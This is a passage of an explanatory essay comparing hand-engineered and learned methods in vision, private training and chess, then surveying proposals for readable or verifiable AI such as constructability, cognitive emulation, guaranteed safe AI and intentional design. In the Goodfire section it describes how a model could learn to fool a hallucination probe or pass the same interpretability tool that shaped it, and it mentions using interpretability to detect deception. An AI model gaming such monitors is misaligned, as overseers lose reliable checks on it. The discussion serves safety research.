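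Recognition and reconstruction need different things from a feature. A classifier should give the same answer when a wheel moves slightly, but reconstruction depends on the wheel's exact position. Csurka, Dance and Humenberger (2018) stress this need for precise locations in *From handcrafted to deep local features*.

By 2017, researchers had trained several descriptors that were better than SIFT at telling image patches apart. *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features* (Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues, 2017) tested them on a common benchmark that included full reconstructions. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) cites that study's warning that good matching scores do not necessarily mean good reconstructions. How the matches are spread over the images also matters.

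In *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020) judged features by the accuracy of the resulting camera positions. They found that well-tuned classical methods could still beat the perceived state of the art. In one example, SIFT, from 1999, did much better than D2-Net, a learned feature from 2019. This example mainly shows how much the rest of the pipeline matters, because they paired SIFT with a carefully tuned procedure for rejecting bad matches and D2-Net with a standard one on its default settings.

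### One network for the whole reconstruction

Researchers then tried to replace the entire pipeline. In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights that takes up to hundreds of photographs and outputs the camera parameters, the distance to every pixel and the 3D points, often in less than a second. Its layers alternate between relating patches within one photograph and relating patches across all of them. Apart from this alternation, the model has almost no 3D geometry built in and learns it from scenes with known shapes.

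Wang and colleagues reported that VGGT often beat methods that rely on slow optimisation, and that adding bundle adjustment improved it further, often substantially. Even without bundle adjustment, computing the 3D points geometrically from the predicted distances and cameras gave better results than using the points that the network predicted directly.

Meza and colleagues tested the newer systems on 25 scenes with camera positions known to the millimetre. The table gives the share of photographs for which the estimated camera direction and position were within a certain angle and distance of the true values.

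| System | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Average time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT (2025) | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2 seconds |
| VGGT-Ω (2026) | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2 seconds |
| COLMAP with learned features and matcher | 57.7% | 73.2% | 199 seconds |
| Standard COLMAP, with SIFT | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 seconds |

COLMAP is the most popular classical program. It has a clear lead at the stricter accuracy threshold, while VGGT-Ω is slightly ahead at the looser one and more than forty times as fast. Some of SIFT's performance comes from COLMAP's highly optimised extraction and matching code. When Meza and colleagues ran SIFT and the learned features through the same matching pipeline, SIFT did worse than the best learned features on a related task, rendering a scene from new viewpoints.

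These scenes also suit classical methods, since the photographs overlap well and the lighting is steady. *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) includes harder collections, such as tourists' pictures of landmarks. It compares GLOMAP, a classical program that positions all the cameras at once, with a single network called π³ and with GLUEMAP, a hybrid that the paper introduces. The score is the share of image pairs whose error is within a limit, averaged over limits from 0 to 10 degrees.

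| Photographs per landmark | GLOMAP with SIFT | π³ | GLUEMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 77.8 |
| 10 | 72.5 | 69.7 | 81.2 |
| 25 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 84.4 |
| All available | 90.1 | 66.2 | 89.1 |

With five photographs, SIFT often finds too few matches, and the network can fill the gaps with what it has learned about how scenes usually look. Extra photographs give the classical program more constraints and improve its accuracy, but they make the network slightly worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that the network has trouble separating relevant from irrelevant information because it relates everything to everything.

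It also takes a lot of memory. On scenes with several thousand photographs, π³ ran out of memory on a processor with 96 gigabytes. The resource use of the layers responsible grows with the square of the number of photographs, and *VGG-T³* (2026) describes a version of VGGT that replaces them.

GLUEMAP uses a network to reconstruct small groups of overlapping photographs, joins the groups with classical methods and finishes with bundle adjustment, which greatly improves precision. On the scenes with millimetre-accurate positions, with errors of up to 1 degree allowed, bundle adjustment raised GLUEMAP's score from 20.3 to 53.0. GLOMAP with SIFT scored 45.6.

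Meza and colleagues got a similar result more simply. They took VGGT-Ω's camera estimates, matched keypoints only between photographs taken near each other, and ran bundle adjustment. They tested each set of cameras by rendering new views and comparing them with real photographs. Scores are in decibels, and a gain of 6 means about a quarter of the squared error. For a scene with a bicycle, one of nine in its collection, VGGT-Ω scored 19.3 in 22 seconds, standard COLMAP scored 25.6 in about nine minutes, and the refined version scored 25.9 in about three minutes. Refinement gave the best result in eight of the nine scenes. On another collection, refining a version of π³ was best in only 10 of 21 scenes, so bundle adjustment cannot always correct a poor starting estimate.

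In November 2026, researchers were still correcting networks with classical geometry. *Refin3R* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes network reconstructions as dense but imprecise, and classical ones as accurate but incomplete. Its system computes accurate points by triangulation and bundle adjustment, then uses another network to spread the corrections to areas that have no such points, like blank walls. The system replaces SIFT matching with a learned matcher, RoMa v2, but keeps the geometry. Pan and colleagues, however, write that SIFT remains "the standard choice" for matching.

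In 2026, classical optimisation refines camera positions to the last few centimetres and joins large collections into one model. Pan and colleagues note that the networks also typically train partly on 3D models that classical programs produced.

Its lead as a standalone method may not last. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) reports that errors fell roughly as a power law as the network grew from 0.2 to 10 billion weights and its training set from a few thousand scenes to two million. The strict score in the first table rose from 11% for VGGT to 55% for VGGT-Ω, which appeared fourteen months later. But bundle adjustment can start from any network's output, so better networks also make better hybrids. Bundle adjustment would probably become unnecessary only if a network's errors were already as small as the errors in locating the keypoints.

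### Training under a privacy guarantee

A trained network can reveal parts of its training data, which is a problem if the data are medical scans. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one example can influence the result. A training procedure A satisfies it if

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models. Here δ is a tiny allowance, no more than 1 in 100,000 for the results below. The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller is stricter. Apart from δ, adding someone's photograph can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, 20 times when it is 3, and nearly 3,000 times when it is 8.

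The usual way to train a network under this limit changes gradient descent in two ways. If one example's gradient is longer than a fixed maximum, the program shortens it to that maximum. It then adds enough random noise to hide what any single example contributed. Each step uses up some of the budget, so training must stop after a limited number of steps.

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, asked whether hand-engineered features would do better under these conditions. They used a scattering network, whose filters are fixed rather than learned. It passes an image through two rounds of wave-shaped filters at eight angles, producing features that change little when the image shifts or turns slightly. It converts each image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, into 243 × 8 × 8 = 15,552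 numbers.

At a privacy budget of ε = 3, a linear classifier on these features reached 67.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a small network on the same features reached 69.3%. The best network trained directly on pixels reached 59.2%. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that private learning had not yet had its "AlexNet moment".

Tramèr and Boneh attributed the scattering classifier's advantage to how fast it learns. Training with noise requires small steps so that the random errors average out, and the budget limits the number of steps. When both took small steps, the scattering classifiers improved much faster than the network even without noise. Having fewer weights to add noise to does not explain the advantage, because on simpler images of digits and clothes the scattering classifier had more weights than the network, 40,000 against 26,000, and still won.

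The scattering features also limited accuracy, and the linear classifier reached only 71.1% even without any privacy limit. Tramèr and Boneh identified two ways to do better, which were to collect about ten times as much private data, which a hospital might be unable to do, or to learn features from public images first. A classifier using features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs reached 92.7% with ε at 2, so scattering features were the best choice only when no suitable public images were available.

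About a year and a half later, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reported higher accuracy than scattering features at looser privacy budgets, without extra data. Many researchers had thought large networks unsuitable because the total noise grows with the number of weights. De and colleagues used networks of 16 and 40 layers and changed how they trained them. One change was to make several shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph and average the copies' gradients before shortening the result, so that all the copies counted as one example. In tests with ε at 8, this raised accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4%.

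The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracies without public data, taking the better of De and colleagues' two networks in each row.

| Privacy budget ε | Scattering features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 8 | Not tested | 81.4% |
| No limit | 71.1% (linear classifier) | Over 95% |

This is the same crossing of learning curves as with HOG, but with the privacy budget in place of the number of labels.

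Engineered features lost their advantage even at strict privacy budgets once networks could train on public data first. After training on ImageNet, De and colleagues' network reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) found that features learned without labels worked better than scattering features for private training.

De and colleagues kept one engineered part, the noisy training procedure, because the privacy guarantee comes from it. The accuracy lost to this procedure depended on the public data available. A 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 alone lost about 14 percentage points with ε at 8. A network first trained on Google's collection of four billion images lost only 1.8 points on ImageNet, from 88.5% to 86.7%. The guarantee does not cover those four billion images, so the loss is smaller partly because less of the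 data is protected.

### Chess

A classical chess program has two main parts. The evaluation scores a position, and the search looks ahead through possible moves to find the one that leads to the best score against good replies.

Most chess engines use a form of alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of at least +0.5. It then examines a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that would leave the program at −3. It can stop examining the second move there, because that move can't be better than the first. Basic alpha-beta search always finds the same score as examining every line to the same depth.

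Stockfish, a free engine, relied entirely on a hand-written evaluation until 2020. Segerie and Gédéon point out that between versions 1.0 and 10 its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Elo differences predict results through the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

so a player 780 points stronger should take about 99% of the points. Segerie and Gédéon take this as evidence that people could make a readable system superhuman without its code growing out of control.

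It is good evidence for chess, although the improvement did not come only from writing better rules. Volunteers' computers tested proposed changes over tens of thousands of games, and the developers used the same system to tune the evaluation. The line count also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the search.

Stockfish was still improving when a neural network arrived to replace its hand-engineered evaluation. Its developers reported that version 11, the last without a neural network, was 50 Elo points stronger than the version before it. Hand-engineered object detectors, by contrast, had levelled off before learned features overtook them.

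Stockfish's developers added a learned evaluation, called NNUE, on 6 August 2020 and kept the existing search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the new version gained about 90 Elo points, which corresponds to a score of roughly 63% against the old one. The network learned from the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. It was small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and because a move changes only one or two pieces, the program could update part of the calculation rather than redo it all. A slower evaluation would have left time to examine fewer positions.

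For almost three years, Stockfish contained both its old evaluation and a neural network. According to the developers' note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they had hoped the old evaluation would give them ideas for improving the network or the search, but it did not. By the time they removed it, the program used it only for nearly decided positions, where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. It accounted for about 25% of the code. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by around 2 Elo points in tests of 100,000 games each.

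Stockfish dropped its old evaluation on 11 July 2023, going by the build in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 24 February 2024. *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, which puts the removal in August, rates the old evaluation about 250 points weaker than the network. Removing it weakened Stockfish by only 2 points because the network was already handling nearly all of the evaluation.

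People still develop Stockfish's search code. The Stockfish team describes the search in version 18, from 2026, as heavily refined. On the fastest hardware, it examines more than 500 million positions a second. The search also adjusts the network's scores using patterns it finds along the way. Human knowledge of chess has partly returned too, as inputs to the network. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, dropped some of those as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. The network learns how much weight to give these inputs by training on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, another chess engine.

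The developer of ShashChess, an engine based on Stockfish, objected on a chess forum to the removal of the old evaluation (amchess, 2023, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*). The old evaluation, amchess argued, had about a dozen factors that a person could understand and switch on or off, whereas the network was a "blackbox". The developer also complained that the community was not interested in helping human players improve. Yet ShashChess would use the old evaluation only in its handicap mode and the network for everything else.

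### Delayed or prevented?

The engineered parts that lasted longest rest on exact theory. The projection formula gives the place where a point will appear in a photograph, the rules of chess determine which positions can follow a move, and a proof connects the added noise to the privacy guarantee. Networks have improved the estimates that these methods work with, but the methods remain in use. Scattering filters and chess evaluations, by contrast, contained people's judgements about what would be useful, and learned versions replaced them once the learned versions worked better. SIFT is somewhere in between, because its descriptor also depends on such judgements but its keypoints are precise enough to be useful in exact geometry.

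A shortage of data seems only to have delayed the replacement of engineered components. Within two years, public images and then better training methods removed most of the advantage of scattering features. In 3D reconstruction, classical programs helped produce the data that the learned systems competing with them needed. Chess had no shortage of data, because a program can generate and score as many positions as its developers have the computing power for.

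When a designed part survived because it met a requirement other than accuracy, it lasted only until someone found a learned part that met the same requirement. In chess the requirement was speed, and NNUE, a learned evaluation, was fast enough. Nobody required a chess evaluation to be readable, and the Stockfish developers removed their hand-written one even though it was still worth about 2 Elo points. Under differential privacy, the designed training procedure survived because every competing method had to satisfy the same privacy guarantee, but learned features could still compete with the designed features used inside it.

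## What do proposals for constructed AI want to build?

Proposals for constructed AI differ in how much people should write or prove and how much should be left to training. In the most ambitious version, the finished system is ordinary code. Other proposals keep large trained networks and put something readable around them.

| Proposal | What people write, check or prove | What still comes from training |
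|---|---|---|
| Constructability | The whole system as reviewed code, or a design that connects small networks | Any small networks, and the language model that writes the code |
| Cognitive emulation | A program that calls language models and uses their answers | The language models |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A model of the world, a definition of safety, and a proof about the system's effects | Possibly the whole system that chooses actions |
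| Intentional design | Which lessons a network takes from its examples | The whole network |

Intentional design has a similar purpose to constructed AI, but it isn't constructed AI in the strict sense because nobody writes the working parts. Its developers explain why they decided against writing them.

### Code in place of a network

Segerie and Gédéon would replace training with a routine that software teams already use. The developers would start with a simple system written in plain code and see where it fails. A language model would then write a pull request, which is a proposed change to the program, to fix a failure or add a skill. Automated tests would check the affected module separately, and language models and people would review the change before accepting it and repeating the cycle.

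Gradient descent leaves no record of why it changed a weight, whereas every change made through a pull request has a description and a date. If a system meant to capture cobras started farming them instead, a reviewer could look for the code that defines its goal, find the change that caused the problem and undo it.

Where plain code is too difficult, Segerie and Gédéon would allow small networks trained on narrow data for narrow jobs, which are therefore unlikely to have learned anything more complex. They also prefer many specialised programs to one general system, so a household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. They hope such systems could be faster than ordinary networks and need less data, but they do not expect them to be more powerful overall.

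One precedent Segerie and Gédéon cite is Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour. In an earlier project, researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than one trained on about 900 human judgements. Eureka's reward functions later outperformed those written by experts. But a reward function only defines the goal, so the robot still has to learn the movements by training. Segerie and Gédéon want language models to write the whole agent, which is much harder.

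Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is closer to Segerie and Gédéon's plan. As it plays, a language model writes small functions for it, such as one for mining coal, and later functions can call earlier ones. Segerie and Gédéon would instead finish and review the whole library of functions before release, remove skills such as fighting humans, and not let the agent learn anything new afterward. The language model that writes the code would still be an opaque network, so they would keep it confined and release only audited code.

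The main uncertainty, called "non-connectionism scalability", is whether a system can reach general ability without being connectionist. A connectionist system spreads its knowledge across many densely linked units, so a single unit need not stand for a single idea. If general ability depends on spreading knowledge this way, dividing a system into readable modules will make it less capable, however good the modules are.

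Segerie and Gédéon use a rough calculation to argue that the code need not be impossibly long. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, the size they give for Apple's macOS. They also compare the roughly 100 person-years spent on IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, with a forecast suggesting that copies of a language model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work. That is about three times their estimate for all of Google's code.

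This calculation covers the amount of code, but the difficulty in vision was knowing what to write. Ten lines for "bicycle" could refer to wheels and spokes, and ten more for "wheel" could refer to curved edges. Eventually some function has to start from the pixels, and the hand-engineered formulas lost too much information at that step.

Better evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers extracted some of its concepts and taught them to grandmasters, so at least part of what the network had learned could be separated from the rest. But the grandmasters already knew how to play, and someone would still have to turn the concepts into code.

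Segerie and Gédéon also think their plan is compatible with the bitter lesson. They read Sutton as requiring computation and search, but not deep learning. A language model that tries thousands of code changes uses both. But Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge still applies, because requiring people to understand every part favours the concepts they already have. Human review also doesn't speed up when computers do, so the plan relies on language models for much of the reviewing.

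### A flower detector made of parts

To test some of this, Segerie and Gédéon tried to build an image recogniser for ImageNet. They used small networks, rather than plain code, to recognise the parts. They limited each network to three layers and 1,000 units, and connected the networks according to a diagram that people could read.

The diagram, which they call an ontology, shows how simple features combine into more complex ones. They had the language model Claude extend one by looking at training images and adding what each image required. In one case, Claude inferred that a construction company's details and safety warnings make up a posted sign, which suggests a temporary fence. The ontology grew in proportion to the number of images, so they thought Claude would have to reorganise it periodically.

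The researchers used a simpler ontology for the detector itself, in which a flower has a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head has petals and a central disk. Their photographs came from a single ImageNet category, which consists mostly of daisies. A program called Segment Anything cut the photographs into pieces. Segerie and Gédéon had hoped language models would sort the pieces into petals, leaves and so on, but the models were too unreliable, so they sorted the pieces by hand.

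They trained a small network to recognise each kind of piece. Another network combined the outputs for petals and disks into a decision about the flower head, and a final network combined the outputs for the head, leaf and stem.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head, using the petal and disk detectors | 25, plus those detectors | 85% |
| Leaf | 960 | About 90% |
| Stem | 960 | About 90% |
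| Whole flower, using all the parts | 25, plus the parts | 76% |
| Ordinary small network | 1,000 | 92% |

Half the test images showed the flower, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The constructed detector was wrong 24% of the time, three times as often as the ordinary network. Its leaf and stem detectors alone had almost twice as many weights as the ordinary network, so its higher error rate was not due to a smaller size. It also had the benefit of the hand-sorted pieces.

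Separate training is a more likely cause. The petal detector learned from single petals on a black background and then had to find petals in whole photographs. As in the old vision pipelines, nothing adjusted this early stage when the final answer was wrong.

The parts did have some of the advantages that Segerie and Gédéon wanted. A single photograph could show that the petal detector was working but the disk detector was not, so the next pull request should fix the disk detector. Replacing the petal detector with one trained from a different random start on slightly different data also did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Layers normally can't be swapped like this between separately trained networks, because the later layers have adapted to the particular outputs of the earlier ones.

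But people can read only the connections between the parts. They can see that a network is labeled "leaf", but they would have to investigate its 960 weights to find out what it responds to. Daisies are also an easy subject for such a diagram. The diagram for every dog breed in ImageNet would include ears, legs and a muzzle, so the detectors would have to capture the small differences between those parts. Most of the difficulty would then move into the networks that people can't read.

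### Small questions for a large model

Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed cognitive emulation in 2023. This approach would use large language models only for small, well-defined tasks inside a readable program. The program would solve problems in steps that resemble human reasoning, so that people could audit it and know the limits of what it can do.

A bicycle shop might want a program to handle warranty claims. The program uses a language model to find the purchase date in a customer's email, and ordinary code checks that the date is less than two years ago. The program then uses the model to classify the damage as one of four kinds, and more code looks up the shop's rule for that kind. If a claim goes wrong, someone can see which step caused it. A strange email also can't make the program pay more than the rules allow. But each call to the model is still opaque, and if the model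 mistakes crash damage for ordinary wear, the readable code will apply the wrong rule.

Connor Leahy, one of Conjecture's founders, wants to use as much code as possible and restrict the neural parts as tightly as possible. Leahy gives recognising dogs as an example of a task that is easy for networks but hellish for programmers. Leahy concedes that no theory can predict which tasks suit code and which need a network. Engineers would therefore have to find the boundary by experiment, as vision researchers did.

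At the end of 2024, Conjecture set out a five-stage plan ending in cognitive emulation. It already had a platform for running these programs and an early version of CTAC, a programming language in which querying a language model is a basic operation. CTAC borrows ideas from a language for writing mathematical proofs, which has a command that tries a step and restores the previous state if the step fails. Such a command would be useful in a program that depends on unreliable answers.

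The next stage was to combine many simple skills without losing track of them, and Conjecture saw Voyager partly as a warning. Voyager had written sensible functions for making a chest and mining coal, but also one for catching five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Each function is easy to read on its own, but thousands of overlapping ones would be hard to understand as a system. Constructability has the same problem, because reviewers could approve every pull request and still end up with a program that nobody understands.

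Conjecture also wanted more control over the knowledge in the language models. It proposed an "empty" language model that would first learn general patterns without facts. People would then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. A coding assistant, for example, would not need to learn human psychology from programmers' comments. Conjecture could not afford to build an empty model, so it was studying how to add knowledge to existing models more predictably.

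Leahy's cognitive emulation is meant to produce useful AI that stays below the level at which its abilities become dangerous and unpredictable. He does not present it as a way to build the most powerful AI.

### A proof around a learned system

Guaranteed safe AI, the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, puts the guarantee on a system's effects. The system that chooses actions can then be a large trained network that nobody understands. The guarantee needs three other components:

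- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

One can write the guarantee as

P(the outcome meets S, according to M) ≥ 1 − ε

where M is the world model, S is the specification and ε is the largest acceptable chance of failure.

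A self-driving delivery cart makes a simple example. The specification is that the cart must never hit a stationary object. The world model contains two assumptions: the brakes take effect within half a second, including the time until the next safety check, and they then slow the cart by at least 4 metres per second every second. If v is the highest speed the cart could reach in that half second, it can stop within

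0.5v + v²/(2 × 4) metres

A trained network proposes the speed. A small program allows it only if the cart's stopping distance at that speed is shorter than the distance to the nearest object, and otherwise applies the brakes. At 8 metres per second, the cart needs 4 + 8 = 12 metres to stop, so the program allows that speed if the nearest object is 15 metres away. Every time the cart passes a check, it still has room to stop if it fails the next one. This proves that the cart can never hit anything, whatever speeds the network proposes.

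Now suppose the road is covered in wet leaves and the brakes slow the cart by only 2 metres per second every second. The cart then needs 4 + 16 = 20 metres to stop, and hits the object at about 4.5 metres per second. The proof contains no mathematical error, but one of its assumptions is false.

The designers could assume the weaker braking from the start. With 15 metres of clear road, that would cut the highest permitted speed from 9.1 metres per second to 6.8, even on dry days. A cautious world model makes the guarantee more reliable but the cart slower than its competitors.

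The proof also takes the distance to the nearest object as given. If the cart measures that distance with a camera, it probably needs a learned vision system to recognise the object, and the proof doesn't cover objects that system misses. The cart could use a laser rangefinder instead, but only because distance is easy to measure directly, whereas no instrument measures whether a message is manipulative.

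The British government's Safeguarded AI programme is trying to develop this approach. Segerie and Gédéon chose a less demanding goal, partly because they expect readable code to be much easier to produce than proofs, and because a proof needs a very accurate model of reality.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) develops this objection with examples from engineering. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The check did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

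Biology is much harder to model. Some supporters of the approach hope for DNA synthesis machines with proofs that they cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of an unfamiliar virus would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating the body would also require accurate starting data, and Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

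A weaker guarantee might be of little use against someone who can keep trying. If a machine blocks 99% of attempts to make a dangerous pathogen, and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even with a perfect proof, the buyer would also have to check that the machine's wiring matches the design in the proof.

Steve Omohundro, co-author of one of the papers Dickson criticises, replied in the essay's comments that he agreed with most of its specific points but not its conclusion. He argued that engineers do not have to prove things about every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to prove things about. He said mechanical and electrical engineers already have formal models and design rules that they have tested against physics. He also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and cited experts who thought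 that by 2026 it would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD.

AI has since met that forecast, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. The objection is mainly about the other two components, the world model and the specification. Even if an AI could prove almost anything, someone would still have to model how the world works and specify what counts as harm.

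Omohundro's reply is most convincing for narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This doesn't require a simulation of the human body, because the machine only needs to compare each order with a list and refuse any match. But a pathogen that isn't on the list would get through. Another commenter on Dickson's essay made a similar distinction for software. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but nobody knows how to state, let alone prove, that it will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests.

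In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, because people still have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. This criticism is fair when the world model is as complicated as the AI. For the cart, though, moving the problem helps a lot, because testing brakes on wet leaves is far easier than predicting everything a large network might do.

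The engineered methods that survived in 3D reconstruction relied on exact and fairly simple theory. Guaranteed safe AI should likewise do best on problems that have this kind of theory, such as keeping a drone inside a fixed area. It has less to offer where safety depends on how people will react.

### Build the car or study the elephant?

All these proposals compete for attention with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network functions by examining its internal parts. Krueger (2022) argues in *Cars and Elephants* that if this can succeed, building a readable system directly might be the better plan.

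Krueger distinguishes two claims. "Weak tractability" means that people could in principle fully understand an AI with general, human-level abilities, given the right tools and instructions. "Strong tractability" means that people could build an understandable AI with these abilities without giving up too much performance. If strong tractability is true, intelligence must rest on principles simple enough for people to recognise, and it is not obvious why extracting them from a messy network should be easier than designing a system around them. By analogy, if someone who wants safe transport has a broken car and a healthy elephant, replacing the car's bad parts seems more sensible than studying the elephant until its behaviour is predictable.

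The argument is conditional, and Krueger suspects that even weak tractability is false. Some concepts, such as fairness, may have no simple core, in which case both approaches face a serious problem.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that nobody has a broken car. Existing designed systems are more like the car in *The Flintstones*, which looks like a car only if you ignore the people running underneath. Researchers don't yet know the principles for building an engine, and they study the elephant to learn them. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder too, because its tools would have to reveal principles that nobody knows. Most people in the field also say they work on it for a different reason, to detect bad behaviour such as deception.

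Wentworth had a more specific objection to systems that combine networks with readable logic. The logic works with symbols, and somebody has to make sure each symbol means what it appears to mean. Training a network to output the word "petal" doesn't guarantee this, since the network may respond to something else that usually accompanies petals. The flower detector has this weakness, because its diagram is only as trustworthy as the labels on its small networks. Checking those labels takes some interpretability, though Krueger thinks a better understanding of training, or careful experiments, could also provide enough confidence in them.

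Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, pointed out that a network might consist of understandable pieces and still be too intricate for people to assemble by hand. Ryan Greenblatt argued that interpretability can be useful without explaining everything, since researchers can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger doubted this and thought they would probably need that kind of detail to be sure.

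Solutions are often easier to recognise than to find. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. But as Krueger points out, a trained network does not come with an explanation of itself, so researchers still have to find one before they can check it. The ease of checking therefore doesn't necessarily favour studying a network that already works.

The vision case gives more support to Wentworth and Nanda. Brendel and Bethge explained part of how networks recognise objects, but knowing roughly what a good system does was not enough to write one, so their BagNets still had to learn how to describe each patch of an image.

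In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, Krueger put the trade-off more simply: "Competitiveness arguments favor reverse engineering. Safety arguments favor engineering." Trained systems are more capable than designed ones but less well understood. Krueger recommends pursuing both approaches.

### Choosing what a network learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a way to combine them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to see what a network is about to learn from each training example and then decide whether the network should learn it.

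Its illustration is a text in which a language model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many directions, each with a label such as "pirate speech". It then estimates how strongly the example would affect each one:

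effect on direction k = average over the text of aₖ × (fₖ · g)

Here fₖ is the direction, aₖ is how active it is at a given point in the text, and g is the gradient at that point. A person or another language model can read the labels and choose to keep the part labeled arithmetic and remove the part labeled pirate.

Removing the pirate direction from the gradient, the obvious method, eventually fails because the examples still reward pirate speech and the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire calls its alternative "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the calculation of gradients in a network).

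One application is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Goodfire trains a probe, a small classifier that detects hallucinations from a model's internal activity, and rewards the model when the probe finds none. The model could learn to fool the probe. To prevent this, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so training can change what the new model writes but not how the copy represents those words internally. Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens (pieces of text) of training, and that the probe still worked on the newly trained model.

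Goodfire rejects writing networks by hand or building in human rules of thumb. It thinks its approach is consistent with the bitter lesson because it spends extra computation on controlling training and leaves the network free to find its own solution. In computer vision, the closer parallel is convolution rather than HOG, though the approach can still discard useful information if someone stops the network from learning something it needed.

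Using interpretability in training also makes it less useful as an independent test. If the same tool shapes a model and then inspects it, the model may pass because it has learned to produce the results that tool checks for. Goodfire suggests using tools that take little compute during training and different, more thorough ones afterwards. It acknowledges that this might not be enough, because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, and a model could violate that assumption in a way none of them would detect.

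So far, its methods can influence fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. Specifying a complex computation and having training reliably produce it is a long-term goal. The labels on directions also need constant checking, because a direction's meaning can drift as the network learns.

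## Do these proposals face the same competitive pressure?

The argument that constructed AI will lose in the way hand-engineered vision did has three premises:

1. People can improve a designed system only as fast as they come to understand the task, while a learned system improves with data and computation, which grow faster.
2. Developers choose whichever system performs best for its cost.
3. A safety guarantee earns too little to make up for weaker performance.

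If all of these are true, a constructed system can lead for years, as SIFT did, but developers will drop it once learned systems get far enough ahead. The vision competitions are good evidence about how fast each kind of system improved and how researchers chose between them, but not about what a guarantee is worth.

### A condition for adoption

A developer who cares only about money should choose the constructed system when

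G > (V − W) + K

where G is the yearly value of the guarantee, V is the value of the learned system's work, W is the value of the constructed system's work, and K is the extra cost of building and maintaining the constructed system.

Suppose a water company wants software to run its pumps. A learned system would save it £10 million in the first year, and new models would raise that by 25% a year. A constructed system would save £9 million in the first year, rising by 10% a year, and would cost £1 million a year more to maintain. It would also come with a proof that pipe pressure will never exceed a safe limit, and the company values that proof at £4 million a year. These numbers are invented.

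| Year | Learned system | Constructed system | Gap plus extra cost | Value of guarantee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10.0m | £9.0m | £2.0m | £4.0m | Constructed |
| 1 | £12.5m | £9.9m | £3.6m | £4.0m | Constructed |
| 2 | £15.6m | £10.9m | £5.7m | £4.0m | Learned |
| 3 | £19.5m | £12.0m | £8.6m | £4.0m | Learned |
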